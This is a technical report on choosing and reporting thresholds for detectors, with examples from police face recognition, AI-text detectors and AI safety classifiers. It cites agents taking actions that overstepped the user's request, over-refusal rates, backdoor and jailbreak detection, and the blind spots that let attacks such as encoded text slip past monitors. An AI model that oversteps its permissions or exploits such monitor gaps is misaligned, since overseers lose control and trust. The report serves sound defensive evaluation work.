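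F1 also depends on the share of targets in the calibration data. The table shows the invented detector's results when targets make up 1% of its real traffic.

| Threshold chosen by | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 1.17 | 12% | 88% | 99 |
| F1, half of calibration cases are targets | 1.06 | 14% | 90% | 126 |
| F1, 1% of calibration cases are targets | 2.57 | 0.5% | 40% | 3.7 |

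If a developer chose the threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced benchmark, this operator would get a detector that flags one harmless case in seven. An operator who accepts the weights that these thresholds imply for each kind of error can use them, but would do better to state the weights and minimise the weighted error directly.

### Starting from review capacity

If reviews can wait until the end of the day, a team with time for 500 cases can rank the day's traffic and review the top 500 without setting a threshold. If alarms need attention at once, the team has to convert its capacity into a false-alarm budget:

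1. Estimate the daily traffic and the number of alarms that staff can review.
2. Subtract the number of correct alarms expected in a day.
3. Divide the remainder by the number of harmless cases in a day.
4. Set a threshold for this FPR as for any other false-alarm budget.

Bista and colleagues consider a team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. A filter with 90% recall sends the team 450 phishing emails to review. At a 1% FPR, it also sends about 500 legitimate emails, or about 750 if the FPR is really 1.5%. If the team can review only 500 emails in total, it can handle only 50 false alarms, which requires an FPR of 0.1%.

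The number of alarms varies from day to day, so the average should be below capacity. If a threshold produces 500 alarms a day on average, about half of all days will have more than 500. Staying within a capacity of 500 on 95% of days requires an average of about 465, or less if alarms come in bursts.

This approach needs traffic counts and a rough estimate of correct alarms, but no estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. It fails when attacks surge. If phishing rises to 5% of mail and the filter still catches 90% of it, correct alarms alone reach 2,250 a day, and the team has to decide which alarms to leave unread.

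### Starting from a required detection rate

Some operators have to catch a stated share of attacks, whatever the effect on harmless users. They can apply the same rules with the two classes exchanged, calibrating on attacks instead of harmless cases. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, do this for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Their detector updates its score after every exchange and ends the conversation when the score crosses the threshold. With scores that rise with suspicion, the procedure is:

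1. Collect n attack conversations, and mark the first unsafe response in each.
2. Choose the required detection rate, such as 95%.
3. Find the highest threshold that stops at least (n + 1) × 95% of the conversations before the user sees the unsafe response.
4. Measure the FPR on ordinary conversations.

With 100 attack conversations for calibration, the threshold has to catch 96 of them. It will then catch at least 95% of future attacks, on average over calibration sets, if future attacks resemble those used for calibration. To have 95% confidence in a detection rate, rather than reach it on average, the binomial formula gives a minimum of 59 attacks for a 95% rate and 299 for a 99% rate, with the threshold just low enough to catch all of them.

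Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers hire randomly chosen teams of testers to produce the calibration attacks. The mathematical guarantee then holds for future attacks by the same pool of testers, but it no longer applies if real attackers study the deployed detector and change their methods.

The detection requirement also puts no limit on false alarms, so blocking every conversation at the start would meet it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports thresholds set for 90% detection on a benchmark of attacks. At these thresholds, one detector had an FPR of 11.6% or 20% on about 1,000 ordinary conversations, depending on the benchmark version, and another had no false positives. An earlier threshold, from a different dataset, had flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in the test. An operator with a required detection rate should also set a maximum FPR, and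 reject the detector if no threshold meets both.

### Messages, conversations and sessions

Whoever sets a false-alarm budget has to specify whether it applies per message, per conversation or per user. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 messages is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%.

Errors within a conversation are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses may set off the detector repeatedly, while most users never do. The share of 50-message conversations with a false alarm can then be much lower than 4.9%, down to 0.1% if every message in the affected conversations sets off the detector.

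An operator can avoid guessing by calibrating on whole conversations. The operator scores each harmless conversation by its highest-scoring message, then applies the Neyman-Pearson rule to those scores. To limit false alarms to 1% of conversations, 299 harmless conversations of ordinary length are enough. If the operator instead calibrated on individual messages and assumed they were independent, meeting the same limit in 50-message conversations would require an FPR of about 0.02% per message, and certifying that rate would take about 15,000 independent harmless messages.

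A detector has even more chances to make an error when it scores a response as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one alarm stops the rest of the response. To keep a single odd token (a word or part of a word) from causing an alarm, they trained a probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens.

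Coding agents raise the same issue with actions. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an FPR of 0.4% per action. Over 100 independent actions, the chance of at least one false block would be 33%. Anthropic therefore made false blocks less disruptive. The agent looks for another way to do the task, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false blocks were independent, the chance that three given actions in a row would all be falsely blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. An agent that keeps trying similar actions will probably be blocked again for the same reason, so the real rate must be much higher.

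Per-session figures can also mislead when they combine correct and false blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But the 10% doesn't measure how often the classifier interrupts legitimate work, because it includes sessions with correct blocks.

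### Several detectors joined by "or"

False alarms also add up when any one of several detectors can raise an alarm. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, combined three signals to detect attacks on models that write by filling in masked text over many steps. With each signal set to 5% FPR, the combined FPR was about 14%. If the signals' false alarms were independent, the combined FPR would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The highest possible rate is 15%, which occurs if no harmless prompt sets off more than one signal.

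To stay within a total false-alarm budget, Bach and colleagues gave each of the three signals a third of it. Apart from sampling error, this keeps the combined false-alarm rate within the budget however the signals are related. With a 5% budget, the combined detector flagged 5.1% of 450 harmless prompts. But the stricter thresholds lowered detection. On the model LLaDA-8B, the detector caught only 14% and 8% of two kinds of attack that plant text in the response before the model fills in the rest.

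An operator can instead combine the signals into one score and set one threshold. Bach and colleagues compared several ways to do this with a 10% budget. For the first of those two attacks on LLaDA-8B, separate thresholds caught 29%, a single threshold on the largest of the three standardised signals caught 30%, and a logistic regression trained on labelled attacks caught 57%. On another model, Dream-7B, the regression caught 78% of the same kind of attack, while separate thresholds caught 91%. Learned weights can therefore help a lot, but they can also do worse than separate thresholds, and they may not suit an unfamiliar attack.

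A single score also needs less calibration data. To certify a total FPR of 1% with 95% confidence, an operator using three separate thresholds has to divide both the 1% and the 5% risk of error by three. That takes at least 1,227 harmless cases, compared with 299 for one threshold on a combined score.

### Two-stage detectors

In a two-stage design, a cheap detector with a low threshold screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. If only the second stage can raise an alarm, then

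combined FPR = first-stage FPR × share of harmless cases passed on that the second stage flags

combined TPR = first-stage TPR × share of targets passed on that the second stage flags

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reconsiders the action with written reasoning. Anthropic's error rates imply the following:

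| Test set | Flagged by first stage | Blocked after second stage | Share of first-stage flags kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents (harmless) | 8.5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 93.4% | 83% | 89% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 98.2% | 94.3% | 96% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also released some dangerous actions. It can't recover anything the first stage missed. The figures for real overstepping are rough because a sample of 52 is consistent with a miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

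The shares in the last column must be measured on cases that the first stage passed on. Multiplying the two detectors' rates on all traffic would be correct only if their errors were independent. Suppose the first detector flags 5% of harmless cases and 75% of targets, and passes those to a second detector that would flag 1% and 50% on all traffic. Independence would give a combined FPR of 0.05% and a TPR of 37.5%. If the first detector passes on every case that the second would flag, the combined rates are 1% and 50%. Depending on the overlap, the FPR could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, and the TPR from 25% to 50%.

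Anthropic's weapons classifiers show strong dependence. A single classifier, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.038% of production queries. Cunningham and colleagues then built a two-stage system. The first classifier used less compute and passed about 10% of traffic to the second, which had the same WildChat setting. If the two classifiers had been independent, refusals would have fallen to roughly 0.004%, but the system refused 0.036%. The comparison is inexact because the second classifier was also a newer model. Still, the first stage seems to have passed on nearly everything the second would refuse, as its designers intended, since they added it to save computation.

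In the final version, a linear probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier. For those cases, the system averaged the two scores, weighting the probe's 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The probe's scores on attacks correlated less with the classifier's than a second external classifier's scores did, so averaging in the probe's scores added more information. The system flagged 0.05% of production queries in a month-long trial. That figure is an alarm rate, not an FPR, because it includes any real attacks.

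Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured the 0.38% increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations. The older figure is per conversation and the newer one is per query, so some of the improvement may come from the change of unit.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe instead. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and raises an alarm if it scores above the upper one. The language model, which takes more compute, decides only the prompts in between. The combined FPR is the share of harmless prompts that score above the upper threshold plus the share that score between the two and are flagged by the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than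 either the probe or the language model alone, although Kramár and colleagues caution that the error bars are wide.

When only the second stage can raise an alarm, the operator can set the final threshold by treating the whole system as one detector. The operator runs harmless calibration cases through the system, and any case that the first stage clears gets the lowest possible final score. The Neyman-Pearson rule then applies to the final scores without any assumption about how the two stages are related. Certifying a combined FPR of 0.05% with 95% confidence takes at least 5,990 harmless cases. If the first stage sends 5.5% of them to the second stage, the second stage has to score only about 330.

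## Deployed systems whose thresholds were disputed

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was marketing to police. The ACLU used Amazon's default threshold, a similarity score of 80%, to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public mugshots. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the software identified 28 of the members as other people who had been arrested. Suppe (2018), in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*, reported that a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of color.

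Amazon objected to the 80% threshold. Wood (2018) wrote for the company in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that 80% suits many general uses but that police should require at least 99%. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2018), Amazon called 80% acceptable for photos of things like hot dogs and chairs. The ACLU answered that Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had set the threshold at 85% in their June 2017 guide to searching arrest photos with Rekognition.

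The ACLU had the stronger argument, because a police force that accepted the default or followed the guide would have used a threshold far from the one Amazon now recommended. Amazon also let customers choose the threshold, and a spokesperson said that setting it below 99% didn't in itself make a police force's use irresponsible.

However, the test couldn't show how many true matches a threshold of 99% would miss. If no member's own photograph was among the mugshots, every match was wrong, so the ACLU measured only false alarms. The FPR was 5.2% per person searched, but only about 1 in 480,000 per pair of photographs, because each face was compared with 25,000 mugshots. An ROC curve would have included the results at both 80% and 99%, but the dispute was about which threshold police would use.

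### A stricter setting, reversed within weeks

British police search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, and Cognitec's software returns the photographs that resemble it most. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) revealed a dispute over the software's threshold. Police chiefs had learned in September 2024 that the software suggested wrong matches more often for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned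 a possible match from 56% to 14%.

The evidence of bias came from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody photographs. The photographs were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. Researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. In the table, TPR is the share of the first group of searches that found the right person, and FPR is the share of the second group that returned anyone.

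| Threshold | TPR, all | TPR, Black men | TPR, Asian men | FPR, all | FPR, Black women | FPR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

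Wilding and Boffey report that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at some settings. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row. It is imprecise, because 0.1% of the searches for white women is about one search, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.70, Black women were about five times as likely to get a false match, but seven in ten searches for them produced one. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 therefore increases the ratio even though fewer people get a false match. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed 17% of the Black men it should have found, compared with 1% of the Asian men.

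The two errors harm different people. As the laboratory points out, a false match harms somebody whose custody photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the submitted picture. A missed match harms the victims of a crime that police fail to solve, or the family of a missing person they fail to identify.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the published results narrow it down. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports detection of "over 99%" at the setting police use. In the table, detection reaches 99% only when the threshold is lowered to about 0.80, so the police setting was probably no higher than that. The *Summary* says bias at that setting occurs "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates a 9.9% FPR for Black women.

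### Were the lost leads real?

The forces complained that the stricter setting had made an effective tactic much less useful. The share of searches that returned any face, right or wrong, fell from 56% to 14%, but that drop doesn't measure how many good leads they lost.

The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that at the stricter setting the software still found at least 92% of the people who were in the database, as it did in the test at 0.90. Since only 14% of searches returned a match at that setting, at most about 15% of searches can have been for someone in the database. Before the change, when 56% of searches returned a match, those searches would have accounted for about 15 percentage points. The other 41 points would be searches that returned only wrong faces, so nearly all the leads that forces lost would have been false.

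The forces could answer that their pictures are worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were generally sharp and well posed. A security camera may catch a blurred face from above. Correct matches then get lower scores, and a strict threshold could remove many of them. The laboratory warns that police may need to tune the threshold to the quality of their images. Both explanations fit the two percentages. Police could decide between them by counting how many matches from past searches, later confirmed by officers, scored below the stricter threshold.

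Police can expect worse results than the test found, because their database is much larger. A search of 19 million photographs has about 105 times as many chances of a false match as a search of 180,000. If each block of 180,000 photographs added the same independent chance, an FPR of 0.2% would grow to 19%. The true figure for each group would differ, because most false matches come from the same group as the person searched for, and the police database isn't balanced. In the figures the laboratory quotes for the three ethnic groups, 69% of those arrested were white men.

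A threshold-free evaluation would have missed the bias. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and the laboratory notes that accuracy was almost identical for every group. Separate ROC curves for each group would have shown little more. At an FPR of about 1%, the software found 98% of Black women and just under 99% of white women, so their curves nearly coincide there. But the same threshold falls at different points on the two curves. At 0.80, the FPR is 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. To give both groups the same FPR, police would need a separate threshold for each, and would first have to guess the race and sex of the person in the picture.

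### Officers as the second stage

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must look for other evidence before acting. According to police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

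This is a two-stage design, so its safety depends on how well officers judge the faces that the software passes on. These are the closest lookalikes among millions of photographs, which makes them harder to tell apart than random faces. In November 2026 the police inspectorate published its findings on how officers use the searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report of them. The inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and some acted without making enough enquiries. Officers also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so some of the people exposed to false matches shouldn't have been in the database.

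These findings weaken the argument for the lower threshold. An operator who relies on human review to justify a high FPR has to show that the review works, and the inspectors found that it sometimes didn't. They reported only a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on matches, which is somewhat reassuring, but that number wouldn't include cases in which nobody recorded the mistake.

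Outsiders had little chance to object earlier. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to an official answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about it more than a year later and called the delay "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

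### A better algorithm, and what "no significant difference" means

Police were also using an old version of the software, 5.5. Cognitec's marketing manager told Biometric Update, a trade publication, that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that Idemia's algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. If that holds in use, police will face less of a trade-off between leads and fairness, because better scores would let them set a stricter threshold and lose few leads.

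Officials often cite such findings in support of a threshold. Computer Weekly reported a similar result for NEC's software at a threshold of 0.6. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports one for Corsight's software at thresholds of 55 and 63, which are on a different scale. But a difference can fail to reach significance because the test is small. At 0.85, the Cognitec software had an FPR of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. The searches for Black women used pictures of only 60 people. Over a year of police use, the same difference in FPR could affect many searches.

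Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, has much lower false-alarm rates than searches of the national database. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned. The lists are far shorter than the national database, so each face has fewer chances of a false match.

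Some police also publish the threshold they use in live deployments. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official log from the port of Holyhead, lists a threshold of 0.64, a watchlist of 1,942 people and 2,038 faces seen over three days, with no alerts. Readers can check such a record, but one deployment is weak evidence of a low FPR. Even with an FPR of 0.15%, about 500 times the Metropolitan Police's figure, there would be about a one in twenty chance of no false alerts in 2,038 faces.

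### When an alarm becomes an accusation

A person falsely matched in a police search can often disprove the match, for example with an alibi. A student whose essay a detector wrongly flags as AI-written may have no comparable evidence. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* notes that AI detectors, unlike plagiarism software, can't point to a source that anyone can compare with the essay.

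OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text in January 2023, when schools were worried about students handing in essays by ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's figures, reproduced in beSpacific's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, it labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts as likely AI-written. OpenAI measured both rates on what it called a "challenge set" of English texts, so they may not match its rates on ordinary essays. Fortune (2023) reported that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the tool would sometimes be wrong and shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. OpenAI later withdrew it, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

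At a 9% FPR, a teacher with 30 honest students would expect to flag two or three of them on every assignment. If one essay in ten is AI-written, only 24% of flagged essays would be AI-written. A stricter threshold would not have fixed the tool. If the scores for human and AI essays followed bell curves of equal width, the published rates would imply an AUROC of about 0.69, and cutting the FPR to 1% would leave a TPR of about 5%. An ROC curve would have shown the weakness as well as the two rates did, because the scores separated human from AI essays poorly.

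A detector much better than OpenAI's classifier can still be too weak to support an accusation. Suppose that one essay in ten is AI-written and that a disciplinary panel wants to be 95% sure before it acts. A flag then has to raise the odds that an essay is AI-written from 1:9 to 19:1, so the TPR must be at least 171 times the FPR. For OpenAI's classifier, the ratio was about 3. The highest acceptable FPR is 0.58% with a perfect TPR and 0.47% with a TPR of 80%, so the customary 1% is too high even if the detector catches every AI-written essay. If only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, the ratio must be at least 1,881, which limits the FPR to about 0.05% even with a perfect TPR.

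Students also submit many essays. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation. But the errors are probably not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style is likely to do so again. A panel might then mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

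A school usually gets a threshold that somebody else set on other people's writing. ModernBERT failed for this reason in Thorat and Caines's mock school deployment, and its curve on the original essays had shown no sign of the problem. A school could measure the false positive rate on its own students' work from before 2022, though students' writing may have changed since. It could also treat an alarm as a reason to ask for drafts or question the student about the essay, which can clear an honest student by providing evidence independent of the detector.

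### Refusals by AI companies

A company that filters requests to its own AI model chooses the threshold, holds the traffic data and decides what to publish. When the filter refuses a harmless request, the user doesn't get an answer, while a missed attack may harm people who have never used the model. Both errors also harm the company, through lost customers and damage to its reputation.

Anthropic's disclosures about its weapons classifiers include calibration data and a target FPR for earlier versions, and the share of real queries flagged. To work out precision, outsiders would also need the base rate. The final version flagged 0.05% of queries. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the system caught them all, 2% of its flags would be correct. If four in 10,000 were, 80% would be. A biologist whose query was refused would judge the filter very differently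 in these two cases, even though the flag rate is the same.

Anthropic reported a false positive rate (FPR) for Claude Code's auto mode, but measured it on its own employees' agents. Outside customers work on other kinds of code, so their rate may differ.

Google DeepMind's researchers disclosed the weights behind their choice, which is rarer. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless security questions much less weight than those on ordinary prompts, and their chosen probe flagged short security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Security researchers would therefore bear a disproportionate share of the inconvenience, and because the weights are public, they can argue that this is unfair. An overall FPR would not show the difference, much as the overall FPR of the police software does not show the rate for Black women. These results come from test prompts,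 however, and the FPR in live traffic depends on what users ask.

OpenAI has published an estimated base rate for messages that suggest psychosis or mania. A similar estimate for misuse, such as weapons or hacking requests, would be harder to produce, because people who make such requests try to hide what they want, and a company can count only the attempts it recognises.

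## What an honest report of an operating point contains

In several of these disputes, outsiders lacked a figure they needed. The Home Office wouldn't disclose the police threshold, and Anthropic's flag rate doesn't reveal how many flags are correct. A report on a detector with a fixed threshold should include nine items:

1. The threshold and the rule that set it. Readers can then see whether it came from a false-alarm budget, from costs or from a measure such as F1, and developers can set an equivalent threshold after an update.
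2. The date on which the developers froze the threshold, and the date on which they first scored the test data. If they froze it after scoring, it may be an oracle threshold.
3. The source, dates and size of the calibration set. Readers need these to judge how closely its harmless cases resemble their own.
4. The realised FPR and TPR on fresh data, with counts and confidence intervals. The target FPR is only what the developers were aiming for.
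5. The FPR for each important group of harmless users, and the TPR for each attack family. A good average can include a group that the detector flags constantly or an attack it never catches.
6. Precision at several base rates. Few readers know their own base rate exactly, and precision depends heavily on it.
7. The unit of decision, such as a message or a conversation. An FPR of 1% per message can mean far more than 1% per conversation.
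8. The full ROC curve. Readers with a different budget can look up the trade-off they would face.
9. The gap between performance at the committed and oracle thresholds. It estimates how much a better threshold could help.

### Where the threshold came from

Medical researchers have had a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) expanded it to 30 items. Under item 12a, researchers should define and justify their cut-offs for a positive result, "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory". Researchers choose an exploratory cut-off after collecting the data, so it is often an oracle threshold. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, which covers dental tests, warns that picking the cut-off with the best results risks overestimating accuracy.

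The equivalent item for models that predict a patient's risk is weaker. Under item 15 of the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), developers should report "details and rationale for any classification and how the thresholds were identified", but they don't have to say whether they fixed the threshold in advance. The item applies only to studies that develop a model, so a hospital testing somebody else's model doesn't have to report where the threshold came from.

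*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD list to AI-based tests. The STARD-AI checklist keeps the wording on cut-offs and adds an item on whether the target condition is distributed in the data as it would be among the intended patients. Readers need to know about that distribution before they rely on a reported precision.

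Researchers don't always comply. The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016. In *Has the quality of reporting improved*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) found that 23 of 39 papers from 2015 (59%) and 19 of 27 from 2019 (70%) reported item 12a adequately, a rise that could easily be chance. Only three of the 2019 papers included a table of test results against true diagnoses, from which readers could calculate the error rates themselves.

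Cut-offs fixed in advance are rare in some fields. *Determining the elastography strain ratio cut off value* reviews an ultrasound measure that helps doctors tell benign from malignant breast lumps. In 62 of its 65 studies, researchers used Youden's index to choose the cut-off from their own ROC curve, and only one study used a cut-off preset by the manufacturer. Cut-offs chosen from a study's own data can vary widely between samples. Levis and colleagues cite a resampling study of a questionnaire for postnatal depression, in which the best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 people and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000.

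STARD requires only that researchers disclose an exploratory cut-off. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) set themselves a stricter rule in *MECHAUDIT-40*. Their detector, MechAudit, reads the activations of five open-weight language models, and they tested it on 40 kinds of attack, from jailbreaks to backdoors planted during training. They fitted the thresholds on a separate calibration set and froze them before scoring the final attacks. They also calculated a threshold for each kind of harmless text and used the highest, so that a large, low-scoring kind couldn't make the threshold too low for a small, high-scoring one.

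### Error rates on fresh data

By construction, 5% of calibration scores lie above their own 95th percentile, so counting alarms on the same data can't show how often the threshold will trigger alarms on new data. Mahato and Ren (2026) disclose this problem with their own results in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They trained probes on the activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, to warn of an approaching failure. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a run with unaltered camera images, then counted warnings on that same run. They call the result "a calibration check rather than a held-out false-alarm estimate" and list in a table what a proper test would require.

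The study also shows why the unit matters. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 for picking out the steps just before a failure. On the unaltered images, its warnings were active in only 2.6% of steps, but a new warning began 3.3 times per attempt at a task. An operator who had to respond to each warning would be interrupted far more often than they might expect from the 2.6% figure. Some warnings may have been correct, though, because the robot failed 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images.

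A report also has to define the detector's target. MechAudit's target is the presence of an attack, whether or not the attack succeeds, so its TPR does not measure the share of successful attacks caught. Between 18% and 49% of eligible attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When Guo and colleagues tried to predict success from activations, their best AUROC was 0.518, close to chance.

The realised FPR matters even when developers have calibrated carefully. Guo and colleagues state that their procedure guarantees an FPR within the 1% budget. The realised FPR was between 0.46% and 0.57% on four of the five models, but 1.55% on a version of DeepSeek-R1. They also report a maximum FPR, apparently the rate for the kind of harmless text flagged most often, and it was 5.2% on the DeepSeek model.

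Their rule is to report detection at 0.1% FPR only if there are enough harmless test cases to measure it, and otherwise to mark the figure "unreported". Their results tables therefore stop at 1% FPR. The spacing of their published rates suggests that each model had roughly 700 harmless test cases, so an FPR of 0.1% would be less than one case. They also require any claim about deployment to include false alarms per 10,000 harmless cases and precision at realistic base rates, but their results tables include neither.

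### Averages that hide a blind spot

Attackers can choose whichever attack a detector misses, so Guo and colleagues report the worst result as well as the average. They excluded each attack from training before testing on it. The figures below are averages over the five models.

| Detector | Average TPR | TPR on worst attack | Attacks with TPR of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechAudit | 81.1% | 50.4% | 40 of 40 |
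| Linear classifier on all layers | 90.7% | 0.5% | 38 of 40 |
| Classifier of words and letter sequences | 92.7% | 0.0% | 37 of 40 |

The average alone would favour the word classifier, which completely misses one attack. Guo and colleagues' detailed results for individual models contradict their conclusion that MechAudit's main advantage is having no such blind spots. One attack trains a model to misbehave when it sees a particular instruction. MechAudit caught 99% of these cases on Llama-3.2 and none on Qwen3. An operator who runs Qwen3 could not see this failure from the average of 67.5%.

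### Two reports of one detector

The table below is a report on the invented detector, whose harmless and target scores follow bell curves 2.33 apart. The report, attack families and user groups are also invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The misleading report beside it reads, in full, "The detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and catches up to 65% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, with 98% precision."

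| Item | Full report (invented) | Misleading report (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Alarm above 2.39 | Omitted |
| Rule | Neyman-Pearson rule, FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence | Omitted; the threshold came from the test data |
| Dates | Frozen on 1 March; test data first scored on 2 April | Omitted |
| Calibration data | 10,000 harmless messages from February, one per user | Omitted; there was no calibration set |
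| Test data | 20,000 harmless messages from March, one per user, and 1,000 attacks; none used before | Omitted |
| Realised FPR | 171 of 20,000, or 0.86% (0.74% to 0.99%) | "1%" |
| TPR | 474 of 1,000, or 47.4% (44.3% to 50.5%) | "Up to 65%" |
| FPR by group | Ordinary messages: 111 of 18,000, or 0.6% (0.5% to 0.7%). Security questions: 60 of 2,000, or 3.0% (2.3% to 3.8%) | Omitted |
| TPR by attack family | Direct requests: 252 of 400, or 63% (58% to 68%). Role-play: 190 of 400, or 48% (43% to 52%). Encoded text: 32 of 200, or 16% (12% to 22%) | Only the best family |
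| Precision | 36% at a base rate of 1%, 5% at 0.1%, 0.6% at 0.01% | "98%", base rate omitted |
| Unit of decision | One message; false alarms per conversation not measured | Omitted |
| Curve | Published in full; AUROC 0.95 | AUROC only |
| Oracle comparison | At most 50.2% TPR at 1% FPR on these test data, against 47.4% at the committed threshold | Oracle result presented as the detector's performance |

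The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For x alarms in n cases, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 171 alarms in 20,000 cases, the formula gives a range of 0.74% to 0.99%. It assumes independent cases, so the test uses one message per user. When neighbouring steps belong to the same attempt, as in the OpenVLA study, Mahato and Ren recommend resampling whole attempts instead.

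All the numbers in the misleading report are correct. The 65% is the TPR for direct requests, the easiest family, at an oracle threshold set so that exactly 200 of the 20,000 harmless test messages exceed it. The 98% is the precision for that family if attacks and harmless messages are equally common. If a buyer's traffic contains one attack in 1,000 messages, about 5% of alarms would be correct. The report also omits that the detector flags 3% of security questions and misses 84% of attacks in encoded text.

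### Better scores or a better threshold

A detector that catches too few attacks may need a different threshold or better scores, and the operator needs both the curve and the committed point to tell which. Suppose two detectors each have a false-alarm budget of 1%. The first has a realised FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 22%, but its curve reaches 50% TPR at 1% FPR, so its operator can more than double detection by lowering the threshold. The second has a realised FPR of 1% and a TPR of 31%. It already uses its full false-alarm budget, so only better scores would help.

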